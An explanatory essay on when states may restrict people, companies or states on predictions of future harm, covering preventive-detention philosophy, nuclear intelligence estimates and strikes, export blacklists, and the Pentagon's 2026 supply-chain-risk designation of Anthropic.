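In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Ashworth and Zedner discuss a broader protection, the presumption of harmlessness, under which the state should presume that a person will not do serious harm, just as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. The argument's premise is that the state must treat adults as responsible for their choices. A responsible adult can obey the law even when strongly tempted to break it. If the state confines him because he will probably break it, it treats him as a hazard rather than as someone who can choose. The state must therefore leave him free until he gives it a reason to withdraw its trust.

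Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, argues that people can forfeit the presumption that they will obey the law, just as they can forfeit their liberty, by committing a very serious crime or a series of serious ones. Walen treats this loss as part of the punishment. Suppose a court sentences a man to 10 years in prison and 25 years without the presumption. During the last 15 years, after his prison term had ended, the state could detain him if he was still dangerous. It seems the court would have to impose the loss at sentencing, because adding it years later would be a new punishment for an old crime.

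Forfeiture is a poor guide to danger because it depends on what people have already done. A man who is certain to kill for the first time keeps the presumption, while a much less dangerous man with a conviction loses it. The UK's requirement of past involvement in terrorism has a similar effect. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* raises a related problem for American bail law, finding no clear constitutional distinction between people awaiting trial and equally dangerous people who have not been charged.

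Walen could answer that forfeiture is meant to determine who is entitled to object when the state acts on a prediction, not to measure danger. A man with no record can object that the state is holding him for a decision he has not made, but a man who has forfeited the presumption cannot. This is reasonable for ordinary crime, where the state can punish a first offence and then protect the public from a second. It works badly when the first offence might kill thousands of people. The chip company, which has never broken the law, would be immune from restraint until it built the prohibited system.

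In more recent work, Walen recognises other grounds for restricting people. According to Rutgers Law's *New Book*, his *Punishment, Penalty, and Incapacitation* (2026) sets out four: deserved punishment, forfeited rights, a lack of accountability, and an enforceable duty to restrict oneself. Someone with a contagious disease, for example, can have such a duty without having done anything wrong.

### The comparison with quarantine

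In 1979, the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman defended preventive detention by comparing it to quarantine. A state may isolate someone with a deadly infection, even if he is not to blame for it, because he endangers other people. If that danger justifies isolating him, a similar danger could justify confining someone who will probably be violent. The US Supreme Court made the same comparison in *Hendricks*.

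Critics object that an infected person spreads disease without choosing to, so isolating him implies nothing about his character, whereas confining a violent person assumes that he will choose to do harm. The contrast is not complete, because many infected people could protect others by staying at home, and a health authority that orders them to do so may not trust them all to do it voluntarily. But the order enforces a duty to stay at home that an infected person already has, while a man with a violent temper has a duty not to hit anyone, which he can fulfil without being confined.

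The chip company is like the man with the temper if the only danger is that its managers will decide to break the law. If its lawful work could cause a catastrophe by accident, it is more like the infected person, and the regulator can restrict it without predicting that anyone will do wrong.

Quarantine also ends when the infection does, and doctors can often test for that. Predictions of violence are much less reliable. According to *The Jurisprudence of Prevention* (1989), when the US Supreme Court approved preventive restrictions, it also adopted features of public health law, such as deference to experts outside the courts and judicial review only after a restriction has begun. Deferring to a doctor who reads a test result is easier to justify than deferring to a psychiatrist who predicts a crime.

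The law professor Christopher Slobogin would regulate preventive detention instead of reserving it for people who have forfeited a right. In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), he considers the objections that predictions are unreliable, that prevention is punishment in disguise, that it violates the principle of legality and that it dehumanises people. He proposes two limits. Under his proportionality principle, the danger the state must show depends on the nature and length of the restriction. His consistency principle compares that danger with the level of risk the criminal law already treats as sufficient. For example, a legislature that imprisons people for possessing a weapon, because a few of them would use it, has accepted that a small risk can justify taking away someone's liberty.

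The comparison can also count against the criminal law. Slobogin himself raises the possibility that some possession offences exceed the state's power to protect the public.

Slobogin's later proposal for sentencing (2021) is more cautious. It would first set the range of sentences an offender deserves, and let a court consider danger only within that range. If a crime deserves between two and five years, a dangerous offender might serve five years and a harmless one two. This avoids much of the dispute about forfeiture, because the proposal applies only to people a court has already convicted. But it gives the regulator no power over a company that has committed no crime.

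### When the evidence is about a group

In practice the regulator will have only a probability, and the proof paradox about the rodeo spectators suggests that even a high one can come from the wrong kind of evidence. In a similar example, a bus hits a pedestrian at night and nobody sees whose bus it is. One company runs 80 per cent of the buses on that road, so its bus was probably responsible, but no evidence connects it with this accident.

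Kaiserman discusses a criminal case with the same structure, in which either Alan or Beatrice has committed a murder, and men committed 95 per cent of past murders. It would be wrong to convict Alan on that basis, but it could be right to convict him on the testimony of an eyewitness who is correct 90 per cent of the time.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is meant to prove. A witness reports a blue bus because the bus was blue, but the company's share of the buses would be the same whoever hit the pedestrian. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a similar point by asking what the evidence would have been if the accusation were false. If another company's red bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness would probably have reported a red bus, but the first company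 would still have run 80 per cent of the buses.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher thought this mattered to the law because of incentives. If a court holds every spectator at the rodeo liable because most of them got in without paying, nobody gains by buying a ticket. Similarly, if a regulator closes every company of a certain size because most of them would build the prohibited system, no company of that size can keep its chips by obeying the law.

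One argument for relying on statistics is that they can be more accurate. A court that relies on the witness in Kaiserman's example will make twice as many mistakes as one that relies on the statistic, and in prevention each mistake may lead to deaths. This is a good argument for using statistics to decide which companies to inspect, since an inspection does little harm to a law-abiding company. It is less persuasive for closures, because the loss is heavy and the company could have done nothing to avoid it.

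### Can a prediction be about one person?

Predictions might be able to meet Thomson's requirement, even though a future act cannot cause evidence that exists today. Kaiserman thinks the philosopher Roy Sorensen was too strict when he argued in 2006 that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by causing it, which rules out verdicts in advance. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she intends to kill a man, and he dies the next day. A court should hear the friend's testimony even though the killing did not cause it, because the woman's intention led to both the remark and the killing. Similarly, a board's secret plan could lead both to the minutes that a regulator reads today and to the prohibited system next year.

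Criminal records are more doubtful as individualised evidence. A record describes one man's conduct, but a risk tool uses it to place him in a group, and would give him the same score even if he were going to live peacefully. A strong personal habit is better evidence. Kaiserman imagines that the driver has sped along the same road every day for 20 years and considers speeding central to his identity. The sheriff can then predict what the driver will do without knowing anything about other drivers.

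Individualised evidence of an intention is hardest to find when the intention does not yet exist. If the chip company's managers honestly plan to obey the law and the regulator only expects them to change their minds, there is no secret plan to find. Investigators might learn that these managers have broken similar promises under pressure, but otherwise they can rely only on how companies generally behave. Strictly requiring individualised evidence would therefore block many of the restrictions that go furthest beyond the criminal law, even if the predictions behind them were accurate.

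### What an overt act adds

Ferzan (2011) argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that the state may intervene once someone has begun a course of criminal conduct. She bases this on self-defence. A man who points a gun at someone and threatens to kill him cannot complain if the victim fights back, even though he might have missed or changed his mind. By making the threat, he has given the victim the right to act on a prediction. Similarly, a person who intends a crime and does something to bring it about cannot complain when the state stops him. A person can still complain if the state restrains him only on a forecast that he will be dangerous one day.

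Ferzan would require a fact-finder to establish that the person has a culpable intention, has acted on it and plans to complete the crime. The state could then supervise him in ways designed to prevent that crime, with regular reviews, until he no longer intended it. Unlike Walen, she does not require a previous crime.

Ferzan thinks that the harms of error support a standard of clear and convincing evidence. When a court convicts the wrong person, the real criminal goes free, but when the state wrongly restricts someone, there may be no dangerous person at all. Mistakenly failing to restrict someone also lets a preventable crime happen. She still tentatively recommends proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the state has far more resources than the individual and fear can lead it to overreact.

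An overt act may be only evidence of what someone would have done, in which case better evidence could replace it. Greene compares a science-fiction arrest, in which mutants who can see the future report that John is plotting to murder his former wife and the police arrest him at his apartment, with a realistic one. In the realistic version, John's friends report the plot, and detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. A court could then convict him of attempted murder. Greene argues that in both versions the police may be acting because of what John would otherwise have done. Anyone who thinks it wrong to punish on that basis may therefore have to reject part of existing criminal law.

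The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, gives this view some support. It defines an attempt as an intention plus a "substantial step", such as lying in wait for the victim, but gives a defense to someone who completely and voluntarily abandons the plan. This defense makes sense if the step matters as evidence, since abandoning the plan suggests that the person would not have gone through with it. But it also makes sense if the person did wrong and no longer needs punishment. Greene concedes that the statutes allow both readings, although in some places the test is explicitly whether the defendant would probably have stopped.

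Greene's comparison understates the importance of the gun. An armed man approaching his former wife's house has started to threaten her, and by Ferzan's reasoning he cannot complain if the police respond. The man at his apartment may have done nothing except plan. An overt act makes the prediction more reliable, and it also weakens the person's complaint if the prediction is wrong. Better forecasting could provide that reliability without an overt act, but it would not weaken the complaint.

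Buying chips has little of either effect. The Code's examples of a substantial step include possessing materials that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances, but a bulk order of chips has an obvious lawful purpose. Disabling an inspector's monitoring equipment or writing software that only the prohibited system needs would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

A legislature could require a licence to buy large quantities of chips and make it an offence to buy them without one. An unlicensed buyer would then have broken a rule it could have followed. Ferzan warns that possession offences intrude on people who intend no crime or would have changed their minds, so this solution is fair only if lawful companies can get a licence easily. But without such a rule, the first unmistakable step towards a prohibited system might be starting to train it, and a regulator that waited until then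 could be too late.

### Companies and states

Smilansky and Walen were defending people who can make moral choices. A company has no conscience to respect, so taking its chips does not treat anyone like a dangerous animal. Governments already require drug companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, and few people regard that as an insult to the company.

But orders against a company also affect the people who work there. Closing the building puts engineers out of work, and a ban on working in the field restricts each of them directly. An engineer who believed she was developing an ordinary service had no culpable intention, so by Ferzan's argument the state has no right to restrict her because of the board's plan. Evidence about the company might justify seizing its chips, but the regulator would need evidence about each engineer before banning that person from similar work.

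The objection to statistical evidence also applies, almost unchanged, to companies. In the bus example, people hesitate to hold a company liable even though nobody would lose their liberty. The argument about incentives may be even stronger for companies, which often plan around the rules they expect.

Forfeiture is poorly suited to companies. The owners of a company with a bad record can close it and start another with a clean record. New owners may inherit a bad record after dismissing everyone responsible for it. A regulator would often learn more by tracking the records of the people who made the decisions.

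Contract law already deals with some wrongs before they happen. In many jurisdictions, a customer can sue a supplier before the delivery date if it is clear that the supplier will not deliver. Kaiserman sees this as evidence that a court may make someone bear the cost of a future wrong. Some judges think that a supplier who announces it will not deliver has already breached the contract, in which case the rule depends on an overt act. Either way, the customer receives money, and a court can correct a mistaken payment more easily than it can revive a closed business.

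A state has no personal liberty to lose, but its citizens do, and they also have an interest in governing themselves. Most have no say in a secret weapons programme. Refusing to sell their government specialised equipment may do them little harm, while a general trade embargo could leave them poorer or short of medicine.

Ferzan's work on self-defence suggests what could justify an embargo that harms ordinary citizens. In her example, a man is at the bottom of a well when his enemy pushes in an innocent person, and he will die if that person lands on him. If he may kill the falling person, it is because nobody can fairly ask him to give up his own life, not because the falling person has forfeited any right. A government that imposes an embargo needs a similar justification, which is harder to provide when the embargo is certain to harm citizens but the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

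## How have governments judged states and firms suspected of building dangerous technology?

Governments have more practice judging suspected nuclear weapons programmes than any other dangerous project. The evidence is usually ambiguous, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Secrecy is ambiguous too, because a state that hides its work may be trying to build a bomb or may have other secrets to protect.

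### What nuclear inspectors must find

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and let inspectors check it. The agency's 35-government board can report a state to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, or breaking its agreement with the agency, for example by leaving material off its declarations. The board can also report a state if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons.

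Neither ground requires proof that the state is building a bomb. The state effectively bears the burden of proof, because it loses if inspectors cannot account for some of its uranium. This rule is reasonable for inspections because the state agreed to it and is usually the only one that knows where its uranium went, though a criminal court could not work this way.

Inspectors' failure to clear a state is far from proof that it has a weapons programme. Suppose that 90 per cent of states with a secret programme obstruct inspectors, and that 30 per cent of states without one also do, perhaps because they think the inspectors are spies. Obstruction then only triples the odds that a state has a programme. If one state in 20 has a programme, an obstructive state has about a 14 per cent chance of having one, which is ample reason to demand more inspections but weak grounds for war.

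The board is also a political body, and it does not treat all breaches alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent preferred for bombs. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

### Iraq: a programme that did not exist

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question. Part of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department's experts thought they were for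 rockets.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart it and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and he had been evasive about whether he had such weapons partly to deter Iran.

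Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed Britain's intelligence on Iraqi weapons and concluded in July 2004 that the government's public dossier had relied on the evidence more heavily than was justified. The dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. Butler attributed part of the mistake to analysts overcorrecting for an earlier one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered a large Iraqi nuclear programme that Western agencies had badly underestimated, and analysts who did not want to repeat that error then leaned towards the worst case.

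According to the journalist Gareth Porter, American analysts later told a presidential commission that they had also reversed the burden of proof, presuming Iraq's programmes were active until evidence showed otherwise. The IAEA's rule puts the burden on the state too, but a state that fails to meet it faces more questions and perhaps sanctions, whereas Iraq was invaded in 2003.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the analysts' conclusion about Iraq's weapons was plausible given what they knew, and that better analysis would mainly have made them less certain. But less certainty could have mattered a great deal, because a government that thinks a programme is 60 per cent likely, and has inspectors on the ground, can wait a few months and learn more. The inspectors in Iraq were already producing evidence that should have lowered the estimate.

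### How often have nuclear estimates been wrong?

One disastrous error does not show how reliable such estimates usually are. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) examined American assessments of nuclear programmes in 16 countries. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. The United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Weapons grade*. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had been too pessimistic, and that independent experts had exaggerated more than intelligence agencies.

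Alex Bollfrass, who searched government archives for Cold War estimates, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates were well over 90 per cent accurate, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He considered Iraq a major exception. The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict for each country's programme, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so many routine correct ones could outweigh a few serious mistakes.

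*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) gives the most detailed figures. It checks nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent were correct, but predictions that a country would pursue the bomb became much more accurate over those years. In 1957 and 1958, only 14 of 32 such predictions were right, compared with 43 of 51 from 1960 to 1966. Analysts had repeatedly made the mistake of suspecting countries such as Canada, Sweden, Japan and Belgium, but later largely stopped doing so.

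Miller's online appendix also compares how likely the analysts thought an outcome was with how often it happened.

| Probability that analysts gave | How often it happened, 1957–58 | How often it happened, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% (17 assessments) | 76% (33) |
| 95% | 80% (5) | 82% (11) |
| 100% | 43% (14) | 94% (31) |

In the 1950s, estimates that expressed certainty were right less than half the time. A government could have learned this only by checking them against what happened, because they sounded as confident as the later ones. Miller attributes most of the improvement to analysts who learned from their early failures, and finds no sign that they simply became vaguer. The sample is less informative than its size suggests because analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the assessments.

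Miller's figures also help to reconcile the other studies. In 1957 and 1958 analysts' errors were mostly overestimates, with 18 false alarms and four missed cases. From 1960 to 1966 underestimates were more common, with eight false alarms and 13 missed cases, but neither ratio was close to ten to one.

This later record is good, but it depended partly on a high base rate. Countries were pursuing weapons, or went on to do so, in 56 of the 156 assessments from the 1960s, or 36 per cent. The analysts identified 43 of these and raised false alarms in eight of the other 100. If equally accurate analysts assessed the 1,000 chip buyers in the earlier example, of whom 2 per cent would build the prohibited system, only about 16 per cent of the buyers they flagged would build it.

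### Iran: non-compliance, then bombs

Even a correct estimate can mislead if readers misunderstand what it covers. In 2007 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment from the term "weapons programme". The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions* recounts that the footnote was overlooked in the uproar that followed, although the US government was trying to stop that enrichment.

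The distinction between having a weapons programme and having the means to start one arose again in 2025. On 31 May the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had still not credibly explained signs of nuclear material at three undeclared sites. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he assessed that the sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

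On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb and did not yet refer the case to the Security Council.

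Israel attacked the next day, saying that Iran was close to a bomb, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and during the war Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. But Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a much higher level than its power reactor needed. With further enrichment, that was enough for about ten bombs.

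The case for bombing therefore depended on Iran's capability and a forecast of what its leaders would do with it. The board's finding did not directly support either, because it concerned old material that Iran had hidden. The bombs fell mainly on enrichment sites that Iran had declared and inspectors had been visiting.

The strikes also stopped IAEA inspectors from visiting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, as planned on 13 June 2025. Iran had told the agency about the plant the day before, and by November 2026 inspectors had still not seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had also not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

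Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. In November the IAEA board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June 2026 the board recalled its finding of non-compliance in a new resolution.

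On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

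The bombing damaged Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and explains why inspectors missed their planned visit in June 2025, but Iran chose to keep them out for the next 17 months. That choice is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would have been before the war, because a government that fears another air raid has reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a bomb.

### When may a state strike first?

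The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers think this rules out striking first, but others accept it in narrow circumstances and cite an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

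Under Webster's test, a state cannot strike an enemy that might finish a bomb in two years, because it still has time to deliberate. President George W. Bush's government argued in 2002 that this made no sense for weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning. Its security strategy favoured acting against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The last chance to stop a nuclear attack may come long before the attack. But any early-stage weapons programme might present such a chance, so this argument alone would have allowed a strike on Iraq in 2003.

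Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, proposed a middle position in 2012. His principles deal with attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, not by states. He proposed that a government deciding whether an attack is imminent should consider how immediate and how probable it is, whether it belongs to a continuing series, how much harm it would do, and whether the government could stop it later with less destruction. The government need not know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. The British government adopted this approach in 2017.

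Bethlehem's factors are close to those in Kaplan's formula, but they usefully add whether the government can safely wait. He did not attach a probability to "reasonable and objective basis", though, and no judge has to approve the decision.

Even read broadly, these principles require an expected attack. Building a weapon is not an attack, and many states with nuclear weapons have never used them. A government that bombs a laboratory must therefore predict both that the weapon will be finished and that somebody will use it. If it thinks the weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being finished, and a finished weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being used, the chance of both is 9 per cent.

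### Did bombing Osirak work?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's government said the reactor would have produced material for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but many people later praised it, especially after Iraq, which still had no nuclear weapon, invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources to test this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building nuclear weapons but had no firm programme to do so. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have watched it. After the attack, Saddam began a secret weapons programme. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead,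 which was slower and harder, but the programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon by 1991, when the Gulf War stopped it.

Western analysts underestimated this secret programme, and their embarrassment later led them to overestimate Iraq. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the false positive of 1981 therefore helped to produce the false negative of the 1980s and, indirectly, the false positive of 2002.

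Her finding is also a problem for a simple use of the threshold formula, because *e*, the share of violations that a restriction prevents, can be negative if a strike makes the target more determined. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb within 15 years, and a strike raises that to 30 per cent. Even certainty about the original 20 per cent would not justify the strike, unless the years of delay were valuable in themselves. One case can't establish how often strikes have this effect. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

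### The American Entity List

Governments restrict companies' trade far more often than they resort to bombing, and on weaker evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them American goods and some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS usually refuses licences for many of the companies on the list.

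The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or "poses a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. The last ground lets officials restrict an organisation for predicted conduct alone. American courts also require "specific and articulable facts" to justify a police pat-down.

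The rule does not quantify its standard of proof, "reasonable cause", or its risk threshold, "significant risk". Federal judges in McCauliff's survey equated a phrase similar to "reasonable cause" with a probability of 41 per cent. If "reasonable cause" means the same, and "significant risk" means 20 per cent, the overall probability of a violation could be as low as 8 per cent. The first draft, which BIS proposed in 2007, had an even lower risk threshold and would have covered organisations that merely "pose a risk" (BIS 2008).

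BIS may also list a company as a significant risk because the company's government keeps preventing American officials from checking where exported goods have gone, even if the company would have welcomed the check. BIS is then in a similar position to the IAEA when the agency cannot verify a state's uranium, except that the company may be unable to let inspectors in.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. One department can therefore keep a mistaken listing in place even if the other three come to think that the company is harmless. This rule strengthens the bias that Anderson noticed among officials who reviewed control orders.

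The list also cannot include Americans. BIS could list the chip company from the earlier example if the company were abroad, perhaps based on its purchases and new engineers, but not if it were in Texas.

### Standards at the UN and in Europe

The UN Security Council keeps a list of al-Qaeda supporters whose assets all member states must freeze. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The first ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, asked whether there was enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing at the time of her review. She thought a criminal standard of proof was inappropriate because sanctions are meant to prevent harm, not to punish.

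Under rules adopted in 2011, a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list after 60 days, unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. A single government can no longer block removal merely by withholding its consent. The ombudsperson deals only with this list, so a company that the UN has listed for helping North Korea's nuclear programme cannot use the procedure.

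The EU's highest court demanded more in a 2013 judgment known as *Kadi II*. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had spent years fighting an EU order that froze his assets because the UN had listed him in 2001. The court held that such an order needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the person challenges the allegations, he does not have to prove his innocence; the authorities must substantiate at least one allegation that is enough by itself to support the order. They may keep some material secret, but if they won't show it even to the judges, the court must decide without it. The court found that the allegations against Kadi did not meet this standard, though the UN had by then removed him from its list on the ombudsperson's recommendation.

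Later that year the same court applied this approach to a suspected supplier of Iran's nuclear programme. The EU had frozen the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, for allegedly installing equipment at the underground enrichment site at Fordow. EU governments produced no evidence and said their sources were confidential. The court upheld the cancellation of the freeze.

The European court requires proof of facts first, as English judges do in child protection cases. This protected Fulmen from an allegation that nobody would substantiate. But the rule also forces a government with good secret evidence to either risk exposing its source or let a dangerous supplier trade. The difficulty would be greater for a forecast, since the best evidence of what a company is planning often comes from someone inside it.

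### Hesai and the Pentagon's list

American courts have recently examined a different list, the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". Listed companies cannot contract with the department and face other restrictions. The department first listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, in January 2024. Hesai sued, and government lawyers reportedly concluded that they could not win (*Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter). In October the department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai, giving more reasons.

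A trial judge upheld the second listing in 2025. He decided that a company can qualify without supplying China's defence industry (Export Compliance Daily, *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company*, 2025). The test therefore covers more than what a company has done for the Chinese military, but it concerns the company's present connections, unlike the Entity List test, which concerns future risk.

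In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), holding that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The court did not decide whether the evidence was sufficient. It left the 2024 listing in force while the department corrected its procedure, and the department had already listed Hesai again in June 2026.

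Four days earlier, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had considered the evidence in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The department had listed DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, partly because the Chinese government had recognised it as a national technology centre. A news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres enjoy, and the department inferred that DJI had received them. There were 1,636 centres, and DJI argued that nothing showed it had received these particular benefits. The judges accepted the inference under the "substantial evidence" test, which asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if the judges would have decided differently. The inference relied partly on what was true of the centres as a group, though the article also reported that DJI had obtained other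 subsidies.

The department was less successful on a second point, DJI's contribution to China's defence industry. It had blacked out its entire explanation of that contribution, and its lawyers offered other reasons in court. The judges refused to accept those reasons because the department might never have considered them, and told the trial court to reconsider the issue, using the secret explanation if necessary.

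Under a deferential test, judges ask only whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion. They will let many doubtful predictions stand, but they can still block a listing that rests on factual errors. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge blocked the department from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, because all of the department's three reasons had factual deficiencies, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

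In the Hesai case, the Pentagon also argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ownership or move assets into new firms. The court wanted an explanation of why Hesai in particular would do that, since its shares traded publicly and it already knew the Pentagon suspected it. The judges accepted that an authority may sometimes act first and hear the company afterwards, citing a case in which officials seized a yacht that its owner could have sailed away. Computer chips are easier to move than a yacht, so a regulator would have a stronger argument for seizing them without warning than the Pentagon had for listing Hesai, a sensor company, without notice.

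## What evidence has been demanded before restricting an AI developer?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, from its supply chain. The Pentagon had listed Hesai and DJI because of their connections with the Chinese state, but it excluded Anthropic because of what the company might later do to its own models. Two federal courts reviewed the decision and reached opposite results within a month of each other.

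This is the closest courts have come to testing a prediction about an AI developer, but the dispute was about who controls a product the government was buying. Nobody accused Anthropic of building a prohibited system, and neither court had to decide whether a government may stop a company from building one.

### A quarrel over contract terms

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

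On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that the company was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the designation on social media on 27 February and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

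Michael's evidence was mostly about the company's attitude. He cited its insistence on the two restrictions and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

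### Two definitions of the same risk

Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his action under each in a different court. Both statutes use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Section 4713, dating from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
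| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
| Milder measures | Must not be "reasonably available" | Must not be "reasonably available" |
| Court and result | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, two to one |

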